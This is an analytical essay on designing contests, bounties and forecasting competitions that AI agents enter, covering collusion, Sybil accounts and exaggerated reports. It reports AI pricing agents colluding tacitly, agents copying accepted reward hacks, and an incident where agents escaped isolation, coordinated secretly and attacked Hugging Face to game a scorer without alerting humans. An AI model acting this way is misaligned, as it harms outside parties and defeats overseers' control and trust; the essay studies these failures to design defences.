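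Contestants in a tournament have a reason to collude because they would all be better off if they all worked less for the same prizes. *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024) surveys the theory and describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Contestants can escape the dilemma with side payments, even when they can't see how hard the others work. If two of them sign a binding contract to split a $10,000 prize equally, each gets $5,000 whoever wins, and neither has a reason to work. An operator with duplicate entries needs no contract, because it collects every prize they win.

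If contestants can watch one another, the sponsor may do better to pay them for their joint result. Each then has a reason to make sure the others work. But under joint pay, contestants also lose nothing by sharing an exploit, so this approach suits a sponsor who can measure the result well.

### When an agreement to hold back lasts

Most colluding contestants can't enforce a contract in court, so each has to trust the others not to break the agreement. Trust is easier if they expect to meet again. Three amounts matter, each for one contest and after costs:

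- *C* is what a contestant earns while everyone keeps the agreement.
- *D* is what it earns in the contest in which it breaks the agreement and the others still keep it.
- *P* is what it earns in each later contest, once the agreement has collapsed and everyone competes normally.

The discount factor *δ*, between zero and one, is the value today of a dollar from the next contest multiplied by the chance that the same contestants will meet again. If an operator values next month's dollar at 99 cents and has a 60% chance of facing the same rival, *δ* is about 0.59.

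Keeping the agreement forever is worth *C*/(1 − *δ*). Breaking it is worth *D* now and *P* in every later contest, or *D* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). The agreement lasts if the first amount is at least as large, which means

*δ* ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *P*)

The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating on the partners. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this condition for two sellers who agree on a high price, and the same condition applies to two contestants who agree to do nothing.

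In the example with a $10,000 prize, each contestant normally spends $1,000 on effort and wins half the time, so *P* is $4,000. If neither makes any effort, each still wins half the time, and *C* is $5,000. A contestant who breaks the agreement does best to put in about 18 points of effort. This costs about $815 and raises its chance of winning to 67%, so *D* is about $5,930. The agreement lasts if

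*δ* ≥ (5,930 − 5,000)/(5,930 − 4,000) ≈ 0.48

Two operators who meet in most contests could keep this agreement going. In a contest held only once, *δ* is zero and the agreement fails. With ten equal contestants, *C* is $1,000, *D* is about $1,540 and *P* is about $700, so *δ* must be at least 0.64. This must hold for all ten, since one impatient operator is enough to break the agreement.

A contestant also has to notice that its partner has cheated. If it detects cheating with probability *ρ*, Keppo and colleagues' condition becomes

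*δ* ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *C* + *ρ*(*C* − *P*))

If a contestant has only a 20% chance of catching its partner cheating, the threshold in the example rises from 0.48 to about 0.82. Cheating is often hard to detect in a contest because the loyal partner would have lost half the time anyway, so one defeat is weak evidence. A sponsor can make detection harder by keeping logs and individual scores private.

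People sometimes work less against a familiar rival, but collusion isn't always the reason. In Vandegrift and Yavas's experiment, the lower performance in fixed pairs came from the less able participants, who may have given up. Goizueta Business School's *Tournament strategies* describes two experiments by Hannan, Towry and Zhang on employees who can watch one another during a tournament. This can lead to collusion or to fiercer competition.

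### Agents that keep prices high

AI agents can collude in this way without communicating. The best evidence comes from simulated markets, where an agent that keeps its price high is like a contestant that holds back effort.

In 2020 Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello let simple learning programs set prices, given only the results of earlier rounds. The programs settled above the competitive price. If one undercut the other, both charged low prices for a while and then returned to high ones. Fish and colleagues (2024) put GPT-4 in the same market and told it only to maximize long-run profit. Prices again rose above the competitive level, and the agents mentioned the danger of a price war in their written plans.

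There is also evidence from real markets in a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, cited in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026). Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not after only one did.

Keppo and colleagues used an older open model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, and set each agent's patience in its instructions. Two patient agents charged 22% more than the competitive price. A patient agent paired with one that cared only about the current round charged 10% more, and two agents that both ignored the future priced competitively. This supports the role of *δ* in the formula. It also means that an operator can pass on its own patience through an agent's instructions, even though a fresh copy of the agent remembers nothing about earlier contests.

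They conclude that collusion weakens as the number of sellers grows, but their figures understate collusion among more than two sellers. They compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and competition should push prices lower when there are more. Lee gives a competitive price of $1.33 for four sellers under the same demand formula. The last column below corrects for this.

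| Patient agents | Above the two-seller competitive price (Keppo and colleagues) | Above the competitive price for that number of sellers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 3% | 15% |

By this measure, four agents kept prices about as high as two did. Five agents never settled on a stable price, so a larger field seems to make collusion harder, though perhaps only with more than four contestants.

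Using different models doesn't reliably prevent collusion either. Lee had the cheapest model from each of four companies set prices in four-seller markets for 200 rounds. Claude-only markets captured 79% of the extra profit available from collusion, Gemini-only markets 72%, and DeepSeek markets 24%. GPT markets captured none because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level.

A sponsor can't count on a mix of model brands to reduce collusion. Mixed markets as a group were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones. Adding Gemini tended to make a market more collusive, and adding Claude less so. Only the market with one agent of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average uniform market. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, a large and a small version of the same kind of model kept prices 21% above the competitive level, while pairing a language model with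 a simple learning program nearly eliminated the increase.

These agents could see rivals' prices after each round, but contestants seldom see one another's effort. A contest with private logs should be less prone to silent agreements than these markets were.

### Copying a cheat that the judge accepted

Contestants can also come to deceive the judge in the same way without any agreement between them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. The agents got programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions were to give the tests no special treatment, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

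When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of each teammate's code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, planting one cheat marked as accepted raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra.

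Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. A rejected entry still shows other agents how to pass the test. Vaid also had an AI reviewer read the code, and the reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After the first round, exposure to cheating neighbors was no longer random, so this comparison is weaker evidence that exposure causes cheating than the experiments with planted records. Cheating also didn't carry over to the next problem, on which all 3,055 agents in the networks followed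 the rules.

Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came before the cheat was accepted. When agents could see one cheat that had not yet been judged, 61 of 80 cheated. That number fell to 12 with one warning and to 2 with two warnings. Once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Most of the other results come from a single model. The agents were also teammates with no prize, so none of them lost money when another succeeded. But agents on a public leaderboard with downloadable entries would see much the same thing as Vaid's agents, and as rivals they would have an extra reason to copy whatever wins. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from view would probably be safer still, but the experiments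 didn't test this.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can break into software through a specified flaw. Each agent had its own task and was supposed to work alone. According to METR, about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages on a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

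Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

The agents therefore looked for a general way to make the automated scorer pass them. Some coordinated the rest, and one that was running out of time handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most hoped to learn how the scorer worked. When METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer.

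The agents had worked out the answers within hours but expected the scorer to also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

METR found that the agents knew the attack was outside their task. Some refused to take part, and others vetoed particular steps, such as emailing the owner of a dataset. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

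The investigation has important limits. OpenAI set its scope, supplied the data and could remove non-public information, though METR says it lost nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. The investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. They caught several errors in the agents' work and expect that others remain. They also couldn't run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved in the incident.

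This was a test with no prize, and one agent's pass didn't lower another's score. As in a competition with a pass mark, sharing an exploit didn't hurt the sharer, and the agents shared freely. We can't infer from this whether they would have shared if only one could win. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others, which suggests that agents may sometimes collude even when it hurts them. But many of them thought they had already spoiled their chances, so the sacrifice may have seemed small.

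The incident is also a poor guide to how often agents would collude, because OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards and trained the models to work together on some other tasks. In a later test based on ExploitGym, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 with ChatGPT's normal instructions and setup.

### Paying contestants to report

A reward for reporting raises *D*, because a contestant that breaks an agreement also collects the reward. In the two-contestant example, a reward of $2,000 raises *D* from $5,930 to $7,930 and the threshold for *δ* from 0.48 to 0.75. The table shows the smallest reward that would break the agreement for operators with different levels of patience.

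| *δ* | Reward needed |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | $570 |
| 0.8 | $3,070 |
| 0.9 | $8,070 |
| 0.95 | $18,070 |

Breaking up an agreement between operators who meet frequently can cost the sponsor more than the prize. The sponsor can spend less by also lowering *δ*, for instance by changing who competes against whom. It also has to fine the other participants in the agreement more than it pays the informer. Otherwise, two operators could stage an agreement, have one report the other, and split the reward.

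Experiments with people give some support to rewarding informers. Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten (2007), in *Blowing the Whistle*, point out that reporting can also strengthen a cartel, because members can threaten to report anyone who cheats on the others. In their one-round pricing game, letting informers off the fine lowered prices, but adding a reward did not lower them further.

*Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson, Le Coq and Spagnolo, 2012) used a repeated game to study cartels. Fines alone led to fewer cartels but higher prices in those that formed. Leniency for informers deterred more cartels, though the surviving ones became more stable. When informers were rewarded, prices fell to the competitive level. The repeated game is closer to a series of contests, so its result is more relevant here.

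It is unclear whether copies of one AI model would inform on each other. None did in July, when nearly all the agents were copies of one model. But OpenAI had offered neither a reward for reporting nor an obvious way to do it, and some agents said they stayed silent because they had no channel. Vaid's results with Claude Opus 5.5 show that an agent will sometimes report a broken test instead of exploiting it, but not that it would report another agent.

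Copies of a model are also likely to make the same choice. If ten agents each have a 10% chance of reporting collusion, the chance that at least one does is about 65% if they decide independently, but only 10% if they always act alike. Sponsors therefore shouldn't rely on copies to watch one another. But if a model tends to report collusion, no copy can safely propose it to another.

The reward for reporting collusion has to reach the operator, since offers of money had no detectable effect on the models in *Artificial Effort*. Operators who compete with one another have a reason to tell their agents to report collusion, even if they all use the same model. An operator running all ten copies has no reason to do so, because it would pay any fine itself.

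### Preventing collusion

Isolation is the best protection when a contest doesn't need agents to share work, because it stops silent copying and open coordination. But isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI tried to isolate its agents, so a sponsor has to test the barriers and watch for messages during the contest. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have triggered an alert more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

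Before the contest opens, the sponsor should have someone solve each task using only permitted methods. For research problems, where nobody knows whether a solution exists, the rules can give credit for a well-supported report that a task is broken, so that an honest agent has something useful to submit. OpenAI is training its models to stop or ask for clarification in such cases. Making sure tasks are solvable takes little effort and removes a strong motive for collusion, but it won't prevent all collusion, because an exploit may still be easier than doing the work.

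A ban on collusion is worth including in the instructions, although the evidence on whether it works is mixed. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which a ban alone didn't reduce collusion between AI sellers, while outside enforcement did. Keppo and colleagues found that another model, GPT-5-mini, did respond to instructions to avoid collusion. A sponsor can combine the ban with a private channel that agents can use to report collusion directly and a reward for their operators.

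## Bounties paid for each finding

Bounties tempt contestants to send in many doubtful results, and someone has to check them all. Much of the experience with this problem comes from bug bounties, in which software makers pay outsiders for reports of security flaws. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) reports that hunters had earned over $7.3 million on HackerOne, a platform for such programs, by May 2016.

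### From report to payment

A typical bug bounty has five steps:

1. A hunter privately reports a suspected flaw.
2. The sponsor's engineers try to reproduce it and decide whether it is a security flaw, an ordinary bug or nothing at all.
3. They check whether someone has already reported it, because usually only the first report earns money.
4. They rate its severity, often as low, medium, high or critical.
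5. The sponsor pays the rate for that severity and fixes the flaw.

Assessing reports takes most of the work. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), by the lead developer of curl, describes how seven experienced maintainers assessed reports about the data-transfer program, which has billions of installations. Each assessment took from hours to several days. Most reports turned out not to describe a security problem.

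Suppose a sponsor pays $5,000 for a high-severity flaw and $500 for a medium one. A hunter who gets a medium flaw rated high by exaggerating it gains $4,500. One who reports a single high-severity flaw as three, because an attacker could reach it in three ways, gets $15,000 instead of $5,000. Sending dozens of weak reports takes little effort, and one of them may be right. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that it is basically unheard of for a researcher to understate a problem.

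The sponsor has the opposite temptation, because it saves $4,500 by rating a high-severity flaw as medium and $5,000 by claiming that its staff already knew about it. The hunter usually can't see the evidence. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes a case in which the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys and got no bounty, because the reviewers wanted proof that would have required an actual attack. The reviewers may have been acting out of caution rather than greed, but the hunter loses the bounty in either case.

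### Who should pay for checking

Laszka and colleagues modeled a hunter who divides time between looking for flaws and checking whether they are real. The hunter's payoff is

*b* · *Φ* · *D*(*t*) − *W* · (*t* + *v*)

Here *b* is the bounty, *t* is the time spent searching, *D*(*t*) is the number of suspected flaws found, *Φ* is the share that are real, *v* is the time spent checking and *W* is the value of the hunter's time. Checking only reduces the hunter's payoff, and false reports carry no penalty, so the hunter submits every suspected flaw without checking it.

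In the paper's main example, scaled to dollars, a valid report is worth $1,000 to the sponsor, any report costs $100 to process, and one suspected flaw in five is real. The best bounty is then $207 per valid report. For every 100 reports, the sponsor gets $20,000 in value from valid reports, pays $4,140 in bounties and spends $10,000 on processing, $8,000 of it on false reports.

Laszka and colleagues compared three remedies. The sponsor can accept reports only from hunters with a good enough record of valid ones, limit how many reports each hunter may send, or charge for each invalid report while raising the bounty for valid ones. The table shows how much each remedy improves the sponsor's payoff. The bounty stays at $207 in the first column, and the sponsor can adjust it in the second.

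| Remedy | All hunters check quickly | Some check slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy | 70% | 31% |
| Limit on reports | 55% | 13% |
| Charge per invalid report | 69% | 52% |

The charge works best with mixed hunters because each can decide how much to check. If the charge is $100, checking one more suspected flaw has an 80% chance of avoiding the charge, so the check is worth up to $80 of the hunter's time. The check also saves the sponsor an average of $80 in processing. A charge equal to the processing cost therefore leads hunters to check whenever they can do it more cheaply than the sponsor.

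The percentages depend on invented parameters, but invalid submissions were a real problem. HackerOne reported that 54% of submissions were invalid before it introduced accuracy requirements and report limits, and about 25% were invalid afterwards.

### When an agent writes the report

AI greatly lowers the cost of writing a report but not, so far, the cost of checking one. Suppose the bounty is $500 and checking a report costs the sponsor $100. If a report takes $100 worth of a person's time to write, submitting it is worthwhile only if it has at least a 20% chance of being valid. Even if every report has only that minimum chance, the sponsor spends an average of $500 on checking for each valid one. If an agent can write a report for $1, the minimum chance falls to 0.2%, and the sponsor could spend an average of $50,000 on checking for each valid report.

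curl ran into this problem in 2025. It received many machine-written reports that looked like careful research but described no real flaw. The confirmed share fell from over 15% to under 5%, according to *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026), a Russian news report. The project ended its bounty at the end of January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems'" in bad faith.

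curl also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, but GitHub gave it no way to publish rejected reports or label the bad ones. It returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying. By then reports had dropped substantially, although Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, wasn't sure how much of the drop was due to the change of platform.

The drop had reversed by May, when the team was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Willison (2026). The reports were also much better than before, and the confirmed share had returned to about 15–16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*. The maintainers took no reports in July so they could rest. In October, about ten reports a day arrived for several days in a row, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

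Ending the bounty may have discouraged people who invented flaws, but it didn't keep the number of reports down. It also can't fully explain why the reports got better, because the models improved during the same period. On one benchmark, language models found under 20% of flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) argues that curl can't reject AI-written reports, because they are typically accurate and ignoring a real flaw would leave users exposed.

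Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity security flaws in public. This lets anyone help assess them, but it also gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them.

### Exaggeration without a bounty

In November, Anthropic's free scanning service, which curl had joined, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one was so wrong that its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of these reports, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year.

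AI-written reports can overstate a problem even when nobody gains by it, as Anthropic's did with no bounty to collect. Part of the difference between Anthropic's reports and curl's assessment arose because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity flaw.

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source software. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in the ledger, of which 217 were marked fixed, 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn. Since September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that Anthropic had reported a further 4,866 flaws to maintainers.

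Comparing 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings makes the fix rate look too low, because most of the findings hadn't reached a maintainer. By October Anthropic had been able to review only about 6,000 of some 29,000 candidates by hand. About 4% of the flaws that were either fixed or reported had been fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) also points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find in their own software and patch quietly. By 30 November confirmed patches had risen to 629, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

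Finding flaws has become much faster than checking and fixing them. Findings are already plentiful, so a sponsor may do better to pay for a tested repair than for a finding alone.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, a US defense research agency, rewarded repairs in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams entered autonomous systems that searched real open-source programs for flaws the organizers had planted. An input that reliably crashed a program earned up to two points, and a patch that removed the flaw without breaking anything earned up to six. Both awards fell by as much as half over time. A patch had to stop every crash that the organizers or any team had triggered through the flaw, so blocking a single input wasn't enough.

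A system could also earn a point for correctly judging someone else's bug report, and a bonus for matching a crash to its patch. A wrong match cost as much as a right one earned. AIxCC (2025), the organizers' scoring guide, then multiplies the total for each program by

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

where *r* is the share of submissions that were accurate. Crashes that nobody could reproduce and patches that fixed nothing counted as inaccurate, and so did redundant patches. A duplicate crash that did reproduce counted neither way.

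Suppose a system submits a crash and its patch as soon as a program becomes available, and matches them correctly. It earns 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points for these three accurate submissions. The table shows what happens if it also submits wrong ones.

| Wrong submissions | *r* | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.996 | 11.95 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.94 | 11.3 |
| 9 | 25% | 0.68 | 8.2 |
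| 27 | 10% | 0.34 | 4.1 |

The first mistake lowers the score by only 0.05 points, so a guess that could earn two more points is worth making even with a 3% chance of success. After nine mistakes, such a guess needs about a 14% chance. This leniency makes sense when a computer can check each crash. If people had to check them, the sponsor could multiply by *r* alone, and the first mistake would lower the score by three points.

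Careless submissions still decided second place. The scores and penalties behind the table come from *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, and the prizes come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

| Team | Before accuracy penalty | Final score | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 393.2 | 392.8 | $4 million |
| Trail of Bits | 220.0 | 219.4 | $3 million |
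| Theori | 227.0 | 210.7 | $1.5 million |

Theori would have come second without the penalties, so its inaccurate submissions cost it $1.5 million. The scores also reflect reliability, because the systems of both runners-up stopped working partway through.

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. Planted flaws give a sponsor a known answer to score against, but a system could have located them by comparing each program with its public version, so the rules banned this.

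### Sharing a reward among several finders

Code4rena, a platform for finding flaws in blockchain programs, pays everyone who reports a flaw during a contest, rather than only the first. Finders earn points, which entitle them to shares of a fixed prize pool. Under the original rule, each of *n* people who found the same serious flaw got

10 · 0.9^(*n*−1) / *n*

points. The factor of 0.9 shrinks the total as reports accumulate, which should discourage anyone from reporting a flaw twice. Repeat reports from one account count as one, according to Code4rena's *Judging criteria*, so a cheat needs a second account.

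A lone finder who also reports the flaw from a second account drops from ten points to nine. But *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math* (Drastic Watermelon, 2025) points out that if one rival has also found the flaw, a second account raises the cheat's take from 4.5 points to 5.4 and cuts the rival's from 4.5 to 2.7. The current formula in Code4rena's *Awarding* uses a factor of 0.85 instead of 0.9. The figures in *Prize-pot Distribution*, from the competing platform Cantina, match the 0.9 version.

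| Rivals who found the flaw | One account, 0.9 | Two accounts, 0.9 | One account, 0.85 | Two accounts, 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 4.25 | 4.82 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 3.65 | 2.41 | 3.07 |

Both versions deter the second account only when no rival has found the flaw. Code4rena also adds 30% to the share of the report it selects for publication, but this doesn't change the pattern if each report is equally likely to be selected.

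With *m* rivals and a factor of *a*, a second account multiplies the cheat's points by

2*a*(*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2)

Cheating is unprofitable against one rival only if *a* is at most 0.75, and against any number of rivals only if *a* is at most 0.5. At 0.5, two honest finders would get only 2.5 points each. The formula treats a second account the same as an honest rival, so lowering *a* to deter cheating also reduces what honest people get when they report the same finding.

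A cheat usually doesn't know whether a rival has found the same flaw. If there is at most one rival, using a second account raises the cheat's expected payout under the 0.9 rule when the chance of a rival is above 53%, and under the 0.85 rule when it is above 73%. Drastic Watermelon notes that some platforms judge reports during the contest and tell finders about duplicates, which means a cheat doesn't have to guess. AI probably makes guessing easier too. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) links duplicates to several people running the same tools.

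Nethermind's *Reward Distribution* sets out a gentler rule for a contest between AI agents. A serious flaw starts with a weight of 16, which falls by one for each duplicate to a minimum of four. If finders share the weight equally, a lone finder who submits the flaw again from a second account loses one point, but a finder with one rival goes from 7.5 points to 9.3 by doing so. Cheating therefore raises the expected score if the chance of having a rival is above about 35%.

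### Keeping out bad reports

A sponsor can require a reproducible demonstration, such as a file that crashes the program. A computer can often test it, which filters out invented flaws with little effort. A demonstration doesn't prove that a bug matters, though. Anthropic's 45 reports to curl came with code to reproduce the problems, but the maintainers still had to decide which ones affected security. Some flaws are also dangerous or illegal to demonstrate, as GitGuardian's leaked keys were.

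A deposit makes the sender bear some of the cost of a bad report. In the example with a $500 bounty and a report that costs $1 to produce, suppose the sender loses a $50 deposit if the report is invalid. Sending it is then profitable only if it has at least a 9% chance of being valid, instead of 0.2%, and the sponsor has to read at most about 11 reports for each valid one. An honest student who is right half the time would make a large profit on average but still needs $50 to start. Cantina keeps deposits only for spam and careless AI reports and refunds those for reports sent in good faith, which is fairer but requires someone to decide what good faith means. Laszka and colleagues note that an earlier proposal to make hunters pay the full processing cost would deter many of them.

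Platforms also restrict people without a good record. Immunefi limits new accounts to one report a day until one of their reports earns money, and the Node.js program on HackerOne blocks newcomers altogether. An operator can open new accounts for its agents, so these limits have to be strictest for newcomers, including some who are honest and capable.

Oyama and colleagues studied what sponsors lose when rules drive expert bounty hunters away. In their model, hunters and attackers race to find the same flaws, and only hunters have to follow the platform's rules. In one numerical example, stricter rules cut the number of expert hunters from about 26 to nine. If reports cost nothing to check, the sponsor's total costs rise by about 9% because attackers win more races, but the rules save money once the cost of checking passes a certain level. The rules do the most harm to companies with the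 most to lose from a break-in.

These figures overstate the harm because the model contains no worthless reports, so it leaves out the main benefit of the rules. Oyama and colleagues also offer a test that a sponsor can apply to its own records. A rule has certainly helped if it saves more than the cost of one break-in for each valid severe report lost. If a rule saves $50,000 a year and drives away three such reports, it has paid off as long as a break-in costs less than about $16,700.

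None of these remedies stops a sponsor from rejecting good work, though a fixed prize pool like Code4rena's removes the financial reason to do so. Another option is a separate arbiter who earns the same fee whatever the decision. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment with an AI arbiter. Forty-five agents searched 15 open-source projects and reviewed one another's findings, while a separate agent decided whether each finding was new and valid. Agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws this way.

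The agents were on the same team and had no money at stake, so the experiment didn't test how an arbiter handles agents competing for money. But an AI arbiter is cheap enough to review every report, and people can hear appeals about the ones with large bounties. Publishing rejected reports, as curl does, lets outsiders see whether the decisions were fair.

### Paying for faults in the judge

A sponsor can also offer a bounty for faults in the contest's own checker. Go back to the contest with ten equal agents and a $10,000 prize. An honest entry is worth $1,000 on average. Suppose an exploit guarantees first place unless an audit catches it, which happens with probability *q*. A contestant who reports the exploit can still compete honestly, so reporting pays better if the bounty is more than

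$10,000 · (1 − *q*) − $1,000

That is $9,000 if there are no audits, $4,000 if audits catch half of all exploits and $1,000 if they catch 80%. The bounty has to be larger if the exploit would also work in other contests. It can be smaller if rivals are likely to find the same exploit, because a contestant who waits may lose both the bounty and the advantage.

The sponsor should pay once for each underlying fault. One fault in a shared checker can affect every task in a contest, and a hunter paid for each affected task could collect hundreds of bounties for it.

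The greater danger is that a bounty pays people to plant faults. Many checkers are open source and accept changes from outsiders. An operator could contribute a useful test that contains a subtle mistake, then report the mistake from another account and collect $4,000. An employee of the sponsor could plant a mistake and have a friend report it. An agent that helps write the checker could introduce a fault by accident, and its operator would profit from finding it.

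To prevent this, the sponsor can freeze the checker before announcing the bounty and pay only for faults in the frozen version. If the checker has to be repaired during the contest, the sponsor's own staff should do it, and nobody who wrote or reviewed the code should be eligible for a bounty on it. These rules exclude some of the people who know the checker best, so the sponsor may want to pay them a fixed fee to look for faults before the contest opens.

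*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) proposes that sponsors insert known bugs into their own software to make bounties more effective. A fault planted in a competition's checker would show whether contestants report it or exploit it. The sponsor would have to make sure the fault couldn't change who wins, for instance by leaving the affected test out of the final score.

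## Forecasting competitions

In a forecasting competition, as in the K Prize, the answers don't exist yet when contestants enter. The sponsor might ask whether a central bank will raise interest rates by June. Each contestant states a probability, and in June everyone can see what happened. A misleading comment in an entry can't change the central bank's decision, so forecasts look much harder to game than programs or essays. Contestants still need a reason to report what they really believe.

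### A score that makes honesty pay

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is a penalty of

(*r* − *x*)²

Here *r* is the reported probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes that the probability is *p* expects a penalty of

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, which depends only on how uncertain the event is. The second term is zero only when *r* equals *p*, so the honest report has the lowest expected penalty. A formula with this property is a proper scoring rule. The table shows how the rule works for someone who believes the event has a 70% chance of happening.

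| Report | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Simpler formulas can reward less accurate forecasts. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, a platform that runs forecasting tournaments, applies this formula to the chance of rolling a six. A forecast of 5% scores 0.80 on average, while a forecast of the true probability, 17%, scores only 0.72.

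A platform can also spoil a proper rule by the way it averages scores over time. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found this flaw on Good Judgment Open, which averaged a forecaster's scores over the time until the question was settled. Take an event that has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, on a question that otherwise stays open for a year. If the event happens, those two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who believes 10% therefore minimizes

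0.1 · (1 − *r*)² + 0.9 · (2/52) · *r*²

and does best to report 74%. Metaculus avoids the problem by keeping the scheduled closing date in the average and counting the time after an early result as zero.

### What a winner's prize does to honesty

Proper scoring encourages honest forecasts if forecasters want the best expected score, but most competitions pay for the best rank. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 70% chance, and the one with the lowest penalty wins $10,000. If all ten report 70%, they tie, and each has an expected prize of $1,000. If one of them reports 100% instead, it wins alone whenever the event happens, so its expected prize is $7,000, even though its expected penalty rises from 0.21 to 0.30.

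The others can respond by exaggerating too. In one stable outcome, seven report 100% and three report 0%. Each then expects $1,000 again, and none gains by switching. The average report is still 70%, but none of the ten has reported what it believes, and the winner is no better at forecasting than the losers.

*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) showed that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically report a probability closer to zero or one than they believe. A good forecaster may even have no chance of winning with an honest report. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the true probability is 50% and three people report 50%, 90% and 10%. Whatever the outcome, either the 90% or the 10% forecast is closest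 to it, so the person who correctly reported 50% never wins.

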